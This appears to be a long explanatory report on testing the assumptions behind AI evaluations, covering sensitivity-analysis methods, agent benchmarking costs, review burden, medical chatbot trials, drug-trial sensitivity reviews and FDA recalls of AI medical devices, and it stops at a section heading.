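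Engineers and biologists have two well-known methods for detecting such effects in computer models. In the Morris method, the analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input once and records how far the result moves, then repeats this from other starting points. The average movement shows how important an input is. If the movement varies a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) gives the number of model runs as R(k + 1), where R is the number of starting points and k is the number of inputs.

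The Sobol method divides the variance of the result among the inputs. According to *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), it takes N(k + 2) runs to estimate the individual effects of all the inputs and their total effects including interactions, where k is the number of inputs and N is the basic sample size. Estimating every interaction separately by brute force requires calculating 2ᵏ − 1 terms, each with its own nested samples.

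For a model of a building's energy use with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts a variance-based analysis at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis. This fits the formulas if R is 10 and N is 1,000, which give 130 runs for Morris and 14,000 for the variance-based analysis. Analysts sometimes use even fewer runs, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applies Morris to a material-strength model with 44.

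Many analysts therefore start with the Morris method and apply the Sobol method only to the inputs that seem to matter, as *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) explains. This is a form of staged evaluation.

These methods suit assumptions that can fail by degrees, such as how much information patients leave out. They are a poor choice for a few yes-or-no assumptions. Six of those have only 64 possible combinations, but Morris at R = 10 takes 70 runs and Sobol at N = 1,000 takes 8,000. At these settings, testing every combination takes fewer runs than Morris for up to six assumptions and fewer than Sobol for up to thirteen. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) adds that Sobol requires independent inputs. Patients often won't meet that requirement, since people who leave out symptoms probably also need longer conversations.

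If a computer can generate the set-ups, the hospital could also test all 64 combinations with only about 206 cases, three or four in each. To estimate each assumption's average effect, it would compare the roughly 103 cases in which the assumption holds with the roughly 103 in which it fails, using the same 206 cases for all six assumptions. Detecting an interaction as large as one of these average effects would take roughly four times as many cases. If the set-ups need real patients, a computer can't generate them, and recruiting people for 64 versions of a study is rarely practical.

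Running six tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If all six assumptions hold and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to fail is 26%. If that risk is brought back to about 5%, detecting a fall from 95% to 83% takes 159 cases per group instead of 103. In the earlier worked example, wrongly abandoning a good system cost the firm more than missing a bad one, so the larger sample may well be worth paying for.

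### What it costs to run the models

Each case also has to go through the AI system. A chatbot that answers a single message uses little computing, but an agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and every step uses computing.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the prices that a public leaderboard listed in June 2026 for testing recent models on several benchmarks. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 report their own testing costs. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents that use websites, and *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients.

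| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of testing one system |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | $715–935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software tasks with images) | 517 | $641–2,270 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $122–1,305 |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | $166–800 |
| BABA-Bench | 47, three times each | $770 |

The BABA-Bench estimate is $5.46 per run for one model, Claude Opus 5. At that price, 103 runs would cost about $560 and 2,200 runs about $12,000. With 103 cases per condition, testing six assumptions one at a time would cost about $3,900, and testing all 64 combinations would cost about $36,000.

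For comparison, the staff time for one setting in the Stanford audit was worth about $6,500–17,000. A hospital that tests one or two assumptions will therefore probably spend less on computing than on staff, but one that tests agents in every combination probably won't. Automatic scoring can cost very little. In *WebArena-Pro*, a small AI model scored 300 tasks for less than $4.

The cost of testing depends heavily on the system being tested. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single software task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and on the "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and memory. Higher spending doesn't guarantee a better score. Hugging Face compares two agents on the same web tasks, one that scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 and another that scored 42% for $171.

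Testing several systems properly multiplies these amounts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Most of that paid for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most hospitals and university groups could not.

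Newer models have also tended to cost more to test. The Decoder reports that running one full benchmark index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as for Anthropic's previous model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, spent about $2,200 on one question-and-answer exam alone.

The company has since moved to a version of the index with more agentic work. For a later model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists an average of $10.85 per task, or $4.47 at the lowest effort setting. The model also scores lower on the index at that setting, 38 instead of 50. A vendor that tests at high effort and then sells the product at low effort therefore makes a false task assumption.

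Saving on computing can make an agent look less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) that agents could use. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do tasks that take about four hours.

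For developers of the most advanced models, whose duty is to find dangerous capabilities, a cheap test can therefore give false reassurance. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the speaker estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, and expects the same capabilities to become much cheaper to run soon afterwards. Waiting would make testing cheaper, but by then many more people could use any dangerous capabilities the tests were meant to find.

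The symptom chatbot is an easier case. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. More computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a chatbot can't examine the patient to check its answer.

Checking the benchmark itself is also fairly cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that it costs $200–400 for an AI auditor to search a 500-task benchmark for faults. That seems worth the money, because some faults are serious. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of one airline customer-service benchmark.

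### Making do with fewer test items

Researchers have found several ways to shrink a benchmark. Computing falls most on ordinary question-and-answer tests, where Hugging Face reports 100- to 200-fold reductions with nearly the same ranking of models. One method, tinyBenchmarks, replaces a 14,000-question exam with 100 carefully chosen questions and estimates the full score with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by about four points for a model that answers 60% correctly.

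Savings are much smaller for agents, because each remaining task is still long. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. These tasks best show which agent is better, while a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't separate them. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it provides is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

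This removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The ranking of agents stayed close to the full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.93 even for agents whose scaffold was new to the method. The predicted scores were much less reliable. The best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in agents' scores when the new agent resembled earlier ones, but 65% when its scaffold was unfamiliar and 54% when a random fifth of the agents were held out for testing.

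Ndzomga argues that most leaderboard users need rankings, and advises against the method when someone needs an absolute score. Regulated settings usually require an absolute score. The EU AI Act requires providers to declare an accuracy level, and a hospital can learn little from a ranking about whether a chatbot is safe enough. The method also needs results from five to ten earlier systems to be reliable, and a hospital testing its first chatbot on its own patients' messages has no such results.

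Shi and colleagues save money within each task instead. They trained a small program on more than 21,000 past runs to predict from an agent's behaviour whether it will succeed. For example, an agent that keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error will almost certainly fail. When the program's confidence in its prediction is high enough, it stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

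On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. The predictions were right 95% of the time, and each agent's score moved by 1.1 percentage points on average. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13–26% of steps and moved scores by one to two points. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring a fall from 95% to 83%, but it could hide much of a fall from 95% to 93%. Small falls also require larger samples, which is where a hospital would most want to save.

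Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, take a different approach that could suit assumption testing better. They use an AI model to rate each test question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. Running a system on 16,108 rated questions produces a profile of its abilities, and a much smaller subset gives consistent profiles. The researchers then use the ratings to predict whether the system will answer a new question correctly.

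With Zhou and colleagues' method, a hospital could in principle rate a sample of its patients' messages and estimate the chatbot's accuracy on them before paying doctors to judge any answers. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than other methods did. But Zhou and colleagues say they don't address every kind of evaluation and leave interactive use for later, so their method might miss the part of the chatbot's loss of accuracy that comes from conversation.

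### How much output people must still check

Testing doesn't end the spending on human labour, because in many regulated firms people continue to check an AI system's work after it goes into use. The share they must check is the review burden. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured it for six tasks that financial firms do every day:

- extracting twelve fields from a fund document
- screening names against a reference list
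- reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions
- classifying clients under EU financial rules
- summarising a long filing with citations
- comparing terms across four filings

Ahuja ran each task with four AI models and three versions of the tool, for a total of 72 configurations. The plain version only did the task. The governed version also had to cite a source passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to respond if the document didn't support an answer. The self-checking version did all of this, then reread and corrected its output. Ahuja ran each configuration three times and scored 5,093 pieces of output in total.

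To pass the demonstration bar, a configuration needed one completely correct run on one case, which is roughly what a vendor shows a client. The production bar had four requirements:

- at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats
- the same output every time from the same input
- at least 95% of cited passages actually present in the source
- a confidence rating that separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is worthless

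Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. A buyer who relied on a single successful demonstration would have chosen an unsuitable tool in 25 of 57 cases (44%). Poor accuracy contributed to 22 of those 25 failures. The other three configurations failed only because their output changed between runs, which anyone could detect by running the same document three times.

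Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Every model extracted the twelve fields perfectly, but average accuracy on reconciliation was only about 80%. One model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciliation. It did little better than chance at judging whether an account balanced, and it found the right discrepancy even less often. No configuration passed at the production bar on either of the two tasks that used real filings, so all 32 passes came from the 48 configurations that used synthetic documents.

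The small samples also make the accuracy requirement stricter than it looks. Ahuja scored an average of about 71 pieces of output per configuration, so one mistake is usually enough to bring the result below 99%. If the pieces were independent, a tool with a true accuracy of exactly 99% would fail about half the time, while one with a true accuracy of 97% would still pass about one time in nine. Some of the 32 passes and 25 failures are therefore probably due to chance.

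To measure the review burden, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the answers with the lowest stated confidence first. Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which the reviewer checks every answer, and then applied it to the other half. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output.

| Version of the tool | Accuracy | Output to check | Kept within the error limit | Response time |
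|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Reviewers must check all of the plain tool's output because it doesn't show where the errors might be. Making the tool cite sources and state its confidence halved the checking and added about two seconds. This did not make the tool more accurate, but it let users skip half of the output at a known risk. The confidence ratings were fairly weak, with an average score of 0.63, which is below Ahuja's own production requirement.

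Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, reduced the burden only slightly further, and didn't reliably stay within the error limit. The governed version also exceeded the limit in three configurations, although Ahuja presents self-checking as the only version that did, and a difference of one in twenty could easily be chance. In hindsight, the self-checking tools needed a burden of at least 47% to stay within the limit. The 44% is lower probably because the reviewer would have skipped some answers that needed checking. Ten extra seconds of computing costs very little compared with a reviewer's time, so the missed errors are a better reason than the delay to avoid the extra pass.

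The value of a lower review burden depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes to do from scratch. If checking the tool's answer takes two minutes, the tool saves 80% of the time when people check every answer and 90% when they check 49% of them. If checking takes nine minutes, the savings are 10% and 56%. A good confidence rating is therefore most valuable for work that requires judgement, where checking is slow. But Ahuja found the rating least informative for that work. It scored 0.52 on summaries of real filings, barely better than guessing.

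The study is a first measurement by one independent researcher. The two bars reflect practitioners' judgement about what a regulated firm needs, and a different accuracy threshold would change the figure of 32. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so the results are probably too favourable. Ahuja also found mistakes in the study's measurements. One answer key was wrong, which marked two models' correct answers as wrong, and a fifth of the apparent citation failures came from converting the filings to another format. Ahuja corrected both errors and published the code, so other researchers can repeat the work.

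No human reviewers took part. The plain tool stayed within the error limit in all 20 configurations only on the assumption that a person who checks a wrong answer always notices the mistake. This is an outcome assumption, and a firm could test it by planting known errors in its reviewers' normal workload and counting how many they catch.

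## Experiments and research reviews: how often a tested assumption proves false

Planting errors in a reviewer's workload, or paying doctors to judge another 103 messages, is worth the money only if the result sometimes changes what the firm does. The earlier worked example used an invented 30% chance that the firm's assumption was false. A few experiments in health care and several reviews of published medical research give some idea of how often tested assumptions prove false in practice.

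### The chatbot trial

The fall from 95% to 34% comes from a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford. Reuters (2026) reports that doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. The researchers recruited 1,298 members of the public and randomly assigned each to one of three chatbots or a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were state of the art in late 2024. People in the control group could use any other method, and most typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

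Participants had to name the condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 95% of cases and the right next step in 56%. Participants using the same models were right in 34% and 44% of cases, respectively. Those using search engines named the right condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage over those using the models.

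The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems researchers found in users' conversations with chatbots. Users often didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in wording led to very different answers. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. In one pair of conversations about the same brain haemorrhage, both users mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and was told to get help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

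The false assumptions accounted for a drop in accuracy of 61 percentage points on naming the condition but only 12 on choosing the next step. The second drop may be smaller partly because the models were less accurate at choosing the next step to begin with, and because there are only a few options to guess from. The next step probably matters more to a patient's safety than the name of the disease, so the famous 61-point figure overstates how much worse the advice became. It also makes the models themselves look better than they were, since they chose the wrong next step in 44% of cases even with complete information.

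The trial also relies on the assumption that people describe symptoms from a written scenario the way they would describe their own. The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person with a real headache might explain it better or worse.

### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial by making the benchmark more like real use one step at a time.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Loss from the previous step |
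|---|---|---|
| Doctors' complete cases, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' wording, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' wording, whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users name the condition | 34% | 30 points |

They attribute the first two losses to task assumptions and the last to outcome assumptions. The split between the first two losses depends on the order of the steps, as the example with the invented 90% for doctors' conversations showed.

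Conversation lowers accuracy more than wording does, whichever is changed first, as long as accuracy with doctors' wording in a conversation is below 79.5%. But that accuracy could well be higher, because a doctor who puts everything into the first message leaves the chatbot little to ask about. The main problem would then be what patients leave out, and a hospital would do better to give them a form with the right questions than to work on how the chatbot handles long exchanges.

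Raman and colleagues point out that the two task assumptions account for 31 points in either order, but this is true only because the user's decision comes last both times. People might decide well after reading a chatbot's reply to a doctor's clear question but badly after reading its reply to their own vague one. If so, introducing the user's decision earlier would also change the 31-point figure. This possibility weakens the finding that task and outcome assumptions each explain about half of the gap.

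The last 30 points are what remains after subtraction, so they combine several effects. Some people ignored a correct answer, which the researchers saw happen, and others picked the wrong suggestion from a list. Scoring may also have affected the figure, if the researchers judged people's answers more or less strictly than the models'. Researchers could measure how often people accept a correct answer directly, by showing them conversations in which the chatbot had named the right condition and counting how many accepted it.

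Despite this weakness, the last step matters most for the decision. Suppose the hospital would offer the chatbot if it beat a search engine. At 64% accuracy, after both task assumptions have failed, the chatbot still looks much better than the roughly 40% that people reach by searching. A hospital that ran only the cheap tests would have found half of the gap and launched anyway, and only an experiment with real users would have prevented the launch. If the hospital had instead required at least 80% accuracy, the chatbot would have passed on patients' single messages but failed on whole conversations, and the hospital would not have needed the expensive experiment. The value of a cheap test therefore depends on the standard the hospital sets beforehand.

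### Whether newer models still fail

In an earlier experiment with doctors' own records, Hager and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of gap between models' scores on medical licensing exams and their diagnoses of real hospital patients. Exam questions supply all the facts, whereas a doctor has to decide which examinations and tests to order. Raman and colleagues report that performance dropped by up to 15%. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models making these decisions also diagnosed patients less accurately than clinicians did. It used the same records to train a model to choose its tests. The training helped, and the model learned to adapt its choices to the individual patient.

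The size of the drop in these results is now out of date, because models have improved enormously. But much of the later work with these records doesn't test the assumption that failed. *MedGuideX* (2026) and *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) both use a version that gives the model the history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports at the outset. A high score on that version would be good evidence that a model can interpret a complete file, but not that it can choose which test to order next.

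More recent models still have trouble with incomplete information from patients. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message and become more alarming later. In July 2026 they tested three models on them, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

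One patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal, but opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When a patient's first words were "chest hurt", all three listed emergency warning signs and asked questions straight away. The models seem to handle complaints much better when they sound dangerous.

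Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. Early self-care advice fell from 9 conversations to 0. This repair takes very little work, and the worked example showed that a test is worth far more when a repair is available. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The study used only four cases, each run once per model and condition, so the results show that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

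False assumptions can also make a system look worse than it is. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which the chatbot told more than half the emergency patients to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how many such failures it finds. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to check a test's assumptions too, since a badly designed test can keep a good product off the market.

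### When people like the advice but care doesn't improve

Many evaluations of medical AI ask doctors or nurses whether they found it helpful. This relies on the outcome assumption that advice they like leads to better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* The model was GPT-4, according to the data archive by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026).

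Community health workers, who have three years of training, examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The workers could revise their plans after reading the model's comments. A physician examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which. A software error initially disrupted the random ordering of the plans, so the physicians' ratings come from a later group of 491 visits. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

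The workers liked the advice. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans and the tests in 33%, and for 95% of patients they reported that the model helped them give better care. They reported an error for only 0.5% of patients, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. In a survey at the end, however, 56% of the workers agreed that the advice had contained errors.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%. The number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per hundred patients.

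The laboratory results show what happened to the workers' use of tests:

| Test | Change after the model's advice | Positive results among these |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 1 |
| Anaemia | 27 added | 1 |
| Urinary infection | 15 added | 1 |

Dropping the malaria tests was mostly sensible, since 30 of the 31 were negative. In the other case, the model told the worker to make sure the test was positive before treating the patient, but the worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The added anaemia tests were positive less often than tests of everyone with symptoms, 11% of which were positive, but with only 27 added tests the difference could be due to chance. The 15 urinary tests cost $7.50 in total, at 50 cents each, and found one infection, which may well have been worth the money. Overall, the model changed how the workers tested but didn't make them significantly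 better at finding sick patients.

Another common way to evaluate such systems is to have experts read the notes afterwards. Three academic doctors did this for 59 of the patients and found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. For the same patients, the treating physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that these particular patients wouldn't benefit. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which. The study therefore shows that one stand-in measure doesn't reliably predict another. It doesn't show whether the revised plans would have made patients healthier, because for ethical reasons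 the workers' plans were never used for treatment.

Abaluck and colleagues checked two further assumptions. One was that workers would filter out bad advice. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they filtered out very little, although this measure assumes that the physician was always right and relies on another AI model to classify the recommendations.

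The other assumption was that the workers' notes contained enough information for the model to be useful. The researchers replaced each worker's description of the patient with the physician's and generated the advice again. Recommendations about tests improved, but the total number of recommendations that moved a plan away from the physician's fell only from 1.32 to 1.25 per patient. The notes were incomplete, so the assumption was false, but a clinic that noticed this first and spent its budget on better notes would have gained little.

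Workers with long training can also fail to filter out a model's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used a method close to one a firm could use to test its own reviewers. The study gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions, together with a model's answers, and didn't warn them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. For a hospital, this means a system can be worth using even if the assumption that physicians will catch its errors is false.

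A larger trial in Kenya also found that documentation and treatment planning improved with an AI adviser, but with no measurable short-term difference in the main clinical outcome, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where 103 clinical officers used the same records system, about half of them with the AI adviser switched on. There could still be a small benefit, or one that takes longer to appear.

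Researchers still use stand-in measures, partly because they are quicker to collect. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered a chatbot study to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Participants who used a specially designed assistant more often felt prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive. The study collected these opinions immediately after the conversation, and the results in Nigeria are a reason not to assume that the appointments themselves went better.

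### Drug research, where testing assumptions is routine

The AI experiments can't show how often assumptions fail in general. Raman and colleagues picked three studies because each showed a gap, and an experiment in which every assumption holds makes a less interesting paper. Drug research provides a fairer sample, because reviewers have collected hundreds of studies and counted how often a sensitivity analysis was inconsistent with the main result.

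The relevant standard is E9(R1), adopted in November 2019 as ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH is a council through which drug regulators agree on common technical requirements. An "estimand" is a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate, including what happens to patients who stop taking the drug. In the version that the FDA publishes as non-binding guidance, a company should:

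- state its key assumptions explicitly and justify them
- plan the sensitivity analyses before seeing the results
- generally avoid changing several assumptions at once, since it would then be hard to tell which one mattered
- report which analyses it planned in advance and which it added later

Stronger assumptions call for more sensitivity analysis. If a company can't thoroughly explore what happens when its assumptions fail, its analysis may not be acceptable as a basis for a decision. The EU's AI rules have no equivalent condition, so a provider can meet the testing duties in Article 9 without working out how far its system's accuracy would fall if its assumptions about the user were wrong.

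The guideline mentions tipping point analysis, which finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and 20 leave each group before the end. Of those who stay, 48 improve on the drug and 40 on the placebo. If the people who left improved at the same rate as those who stayed, the totals are 60 and 50. If the placebo total stays at 50, the drug's advantage disappears only when the number of improvements among the 20 who left the drug group falls from 12 to 2. Experts can then discuss whether such a low number is plausible, which is easier than deciding whether the original assumption is exactly true.

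A hospital could do the same before testing its chatbot. If people who search the internet are right about 40% of the time and the benchmark score is 95%, the hospital can ask whether a loss of 55 points is conceivable. Most people would probably have said no before the Oxford trial, so the technique depends on the judgement of the people applying it.

Six years after the guideline was adopted, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) were still compiling a list of topics that needed clarification, in a document also called *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*.

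### What the reviews found

*Evaluating the agreement between sensitivity and primary analyses in observational studies* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 256 studies of drug effects published between 2018 and 2020. These studies used routinely collected health data, such as patient records, so they depend heavily on assumptions about who received which drug and why. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* covers trials in which researchers compare treated patients with people outside the trial, assuming that the two groups are similar enough.

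| | Xu and colleagues | Externally controlled trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a sensitivity analysis | 152 of 256 (59%) | 32 (18%) |
| Result differed from the main one | 71 of the 131 with clear reports (54%) | 8 of the 30 that gave results (27%) |
| Discussed the difference | 9 of 71 (13%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

In the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, the size of the drug's effect differed by 24% on average between the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. Of the 145 sensitivity analyses that were inconsistent with the main analysis, 59 used a different definition (of who counts as treated, for instance), 39 a different study design, and 38 a different statistical model.

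The 54% is the share of studies with at least one disagreement, which rises with the number of analyses. Studies that ran three or more analyses were more likely to have one. If the 131 studies averaged four analyses each, about 28% of the analyses disagreed. That is close to the 30% in the worked example, but the comparison is loose. A 24% change in a drug's effect often wouldn't change what a doctor prescribes, whereas the failure in the worked example turns a €2m gain into a €1m loss. On the other hand, the 28% may understate how often assumptions fail, because researchers choose which analyses to run and report, and some may avoid the ones most likely to cause trouble.

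More worryingly, in 62 of the 71 studies the researchers either wrote that the disagreement had no impact or didn't mention it. It may have been unimportant in some of those studies, but it is hard to believe that this was true of nearly all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose the firm in the worked example acts on a failed test only 13% of the time and otherwise launches anyway. The test is then worth about €13,000 instead of €100,000, so even the cheap €50,000 test costs more than it is worth.

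Older figures suggest that sensitivity analysis used to be even less common. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* found one in 13 of 64 articles in medical journals and 22 of 71 in health economics journals. Only 6 of those 35 articles tested what the tutorial classes as key assumptions. Most of the others tried a different method of analysis or outcome definition, or dealt with missing data. *A review on the utility of sensitivity analysis in trauma research* puts the share among randomised trials at 17%. The higher share in Xu and colleagues' sample doesn't show that E9(R1) worked, because the sample covers a different kind of study and many of its articles predate the guideline.

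### An experiment on assumption testing itself

These trials and reviews show that assumptions are often wrong, sometimes by a lot. But none of them compares teams told to test their assumptions with teams left to work as usual, so they don't establish that requiring such tests would improve decisions. The drug researchers who ignored their own sensitivity analyses are a good reason to doubt that it would.

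A direct experiment would take hospitals about to introduce an AI system, randomly assign half of them to test their assumptions first, and count how many launches go badly in each group. If 30% of launches go badly without assumption testing and 15% with it, the experiment would need 118 hospitals per group, based on the sample size formula for comparing two proportions. Hospitals would also have to agree on what counts as a bad launch and report each one.

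A much smaller experiment could test whether stating assumptions helps people predict a system's performance. Researchers could give hospital managers the 95% benchmark score, give half of them a completed BenchmarkCard as well, and ask everyone to predict how often patients using the chatbot would name the right condition. They could then compare the predictions with the known result of 34%, as long as the managers hadn't already heard about the trial. This might take an afternoon and a few dozen people per group. It would measure only forecasts, and a manager who correctly predicts a poor result may still go ahead with a launch that has already been announced.

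## Observational studies: whether more testing before sale is followed by fewer failures

Until somebody runs such an experiment, researchers can compare how often thoroughly tested products and barely tested ones later fail. Medical devices suit this approach because the FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind them and records of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product already on sale. But nobody chose at random which devices to test thoroughly. If the thoroughly tested ones fail less often, testing may be the reason, or they may have been safer to begin with.

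### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. Because recalls are rare, this means devices with no reported validation were almost three times as likely to be recalled.

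About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The clearance process may overlook early failures, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but many AI devices are also recent, and a device cleared in 2023 hadn't yet had time for a late recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices from the same FDA list. Their raw figures look much like the earlier result:

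| Clinical study in the FDA's documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of this difference disappeared after adjustment for other features of the devices. The estimated hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 1.39 for devices whose documents don't mention a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

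Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The result for devices explicitly documented as having no study apparently didn't meet even that standard, although the effect should be clearest there. For a typical device, the model's predicted chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. If the whole difference were due to the studies, manufacturers would have to study about 80 such devices to prevent one recall in the first year.

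Hardware is a likely reason the estimate shrinks. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. If half of the devices with no reported study contained hardware, but only a tenth of those with a study did, recall rates of 12% with hardware and 2% without would produce overall rates of 7% for devices without a study and 3% for devices with one, even if clinical studies made no difference. Those are close to the real rates of 7.5% and 2.6%. The hardware shares are invented, but they add up to about the right number of hardware devices.

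Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, so their estimate may partly reflect faulty equipment. The two studies also differ in other ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled devices | 60 of 950 | 43 of 903 |
| What the analysis predicts | Whether a recall happened | How soon it happened |
| No mention of a study | Apparently counted as unvalidated | A separate group |
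| Adjusts for hardware | No | Yes |
| Adjusts for safety reports after sale | No | Yes |

The last row suggests that the second estimate may be too low. When a poorly tested device fails, users report problems and the manufacturer then recalls it, so holding those reports constant removes part of the effect being measured. The statistical method also pulls weak associations toward zero, which is sensible with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalls, but makes a moderate effect hard to detect. The interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes both 1, which would mean no association, and the earlier estimate of 2.8. Ren and colleagues therefore haven't refuted the earlier finding, but they have shown that it depends heavily on what the analysis holds constant.

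The later project *PROACTIVE-AI* trained a program to predict recalls and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor. It used the data that Lee and colleagues had compiled, so it would probably find the same pattern whether or not testing caused it.

### What a recall measures

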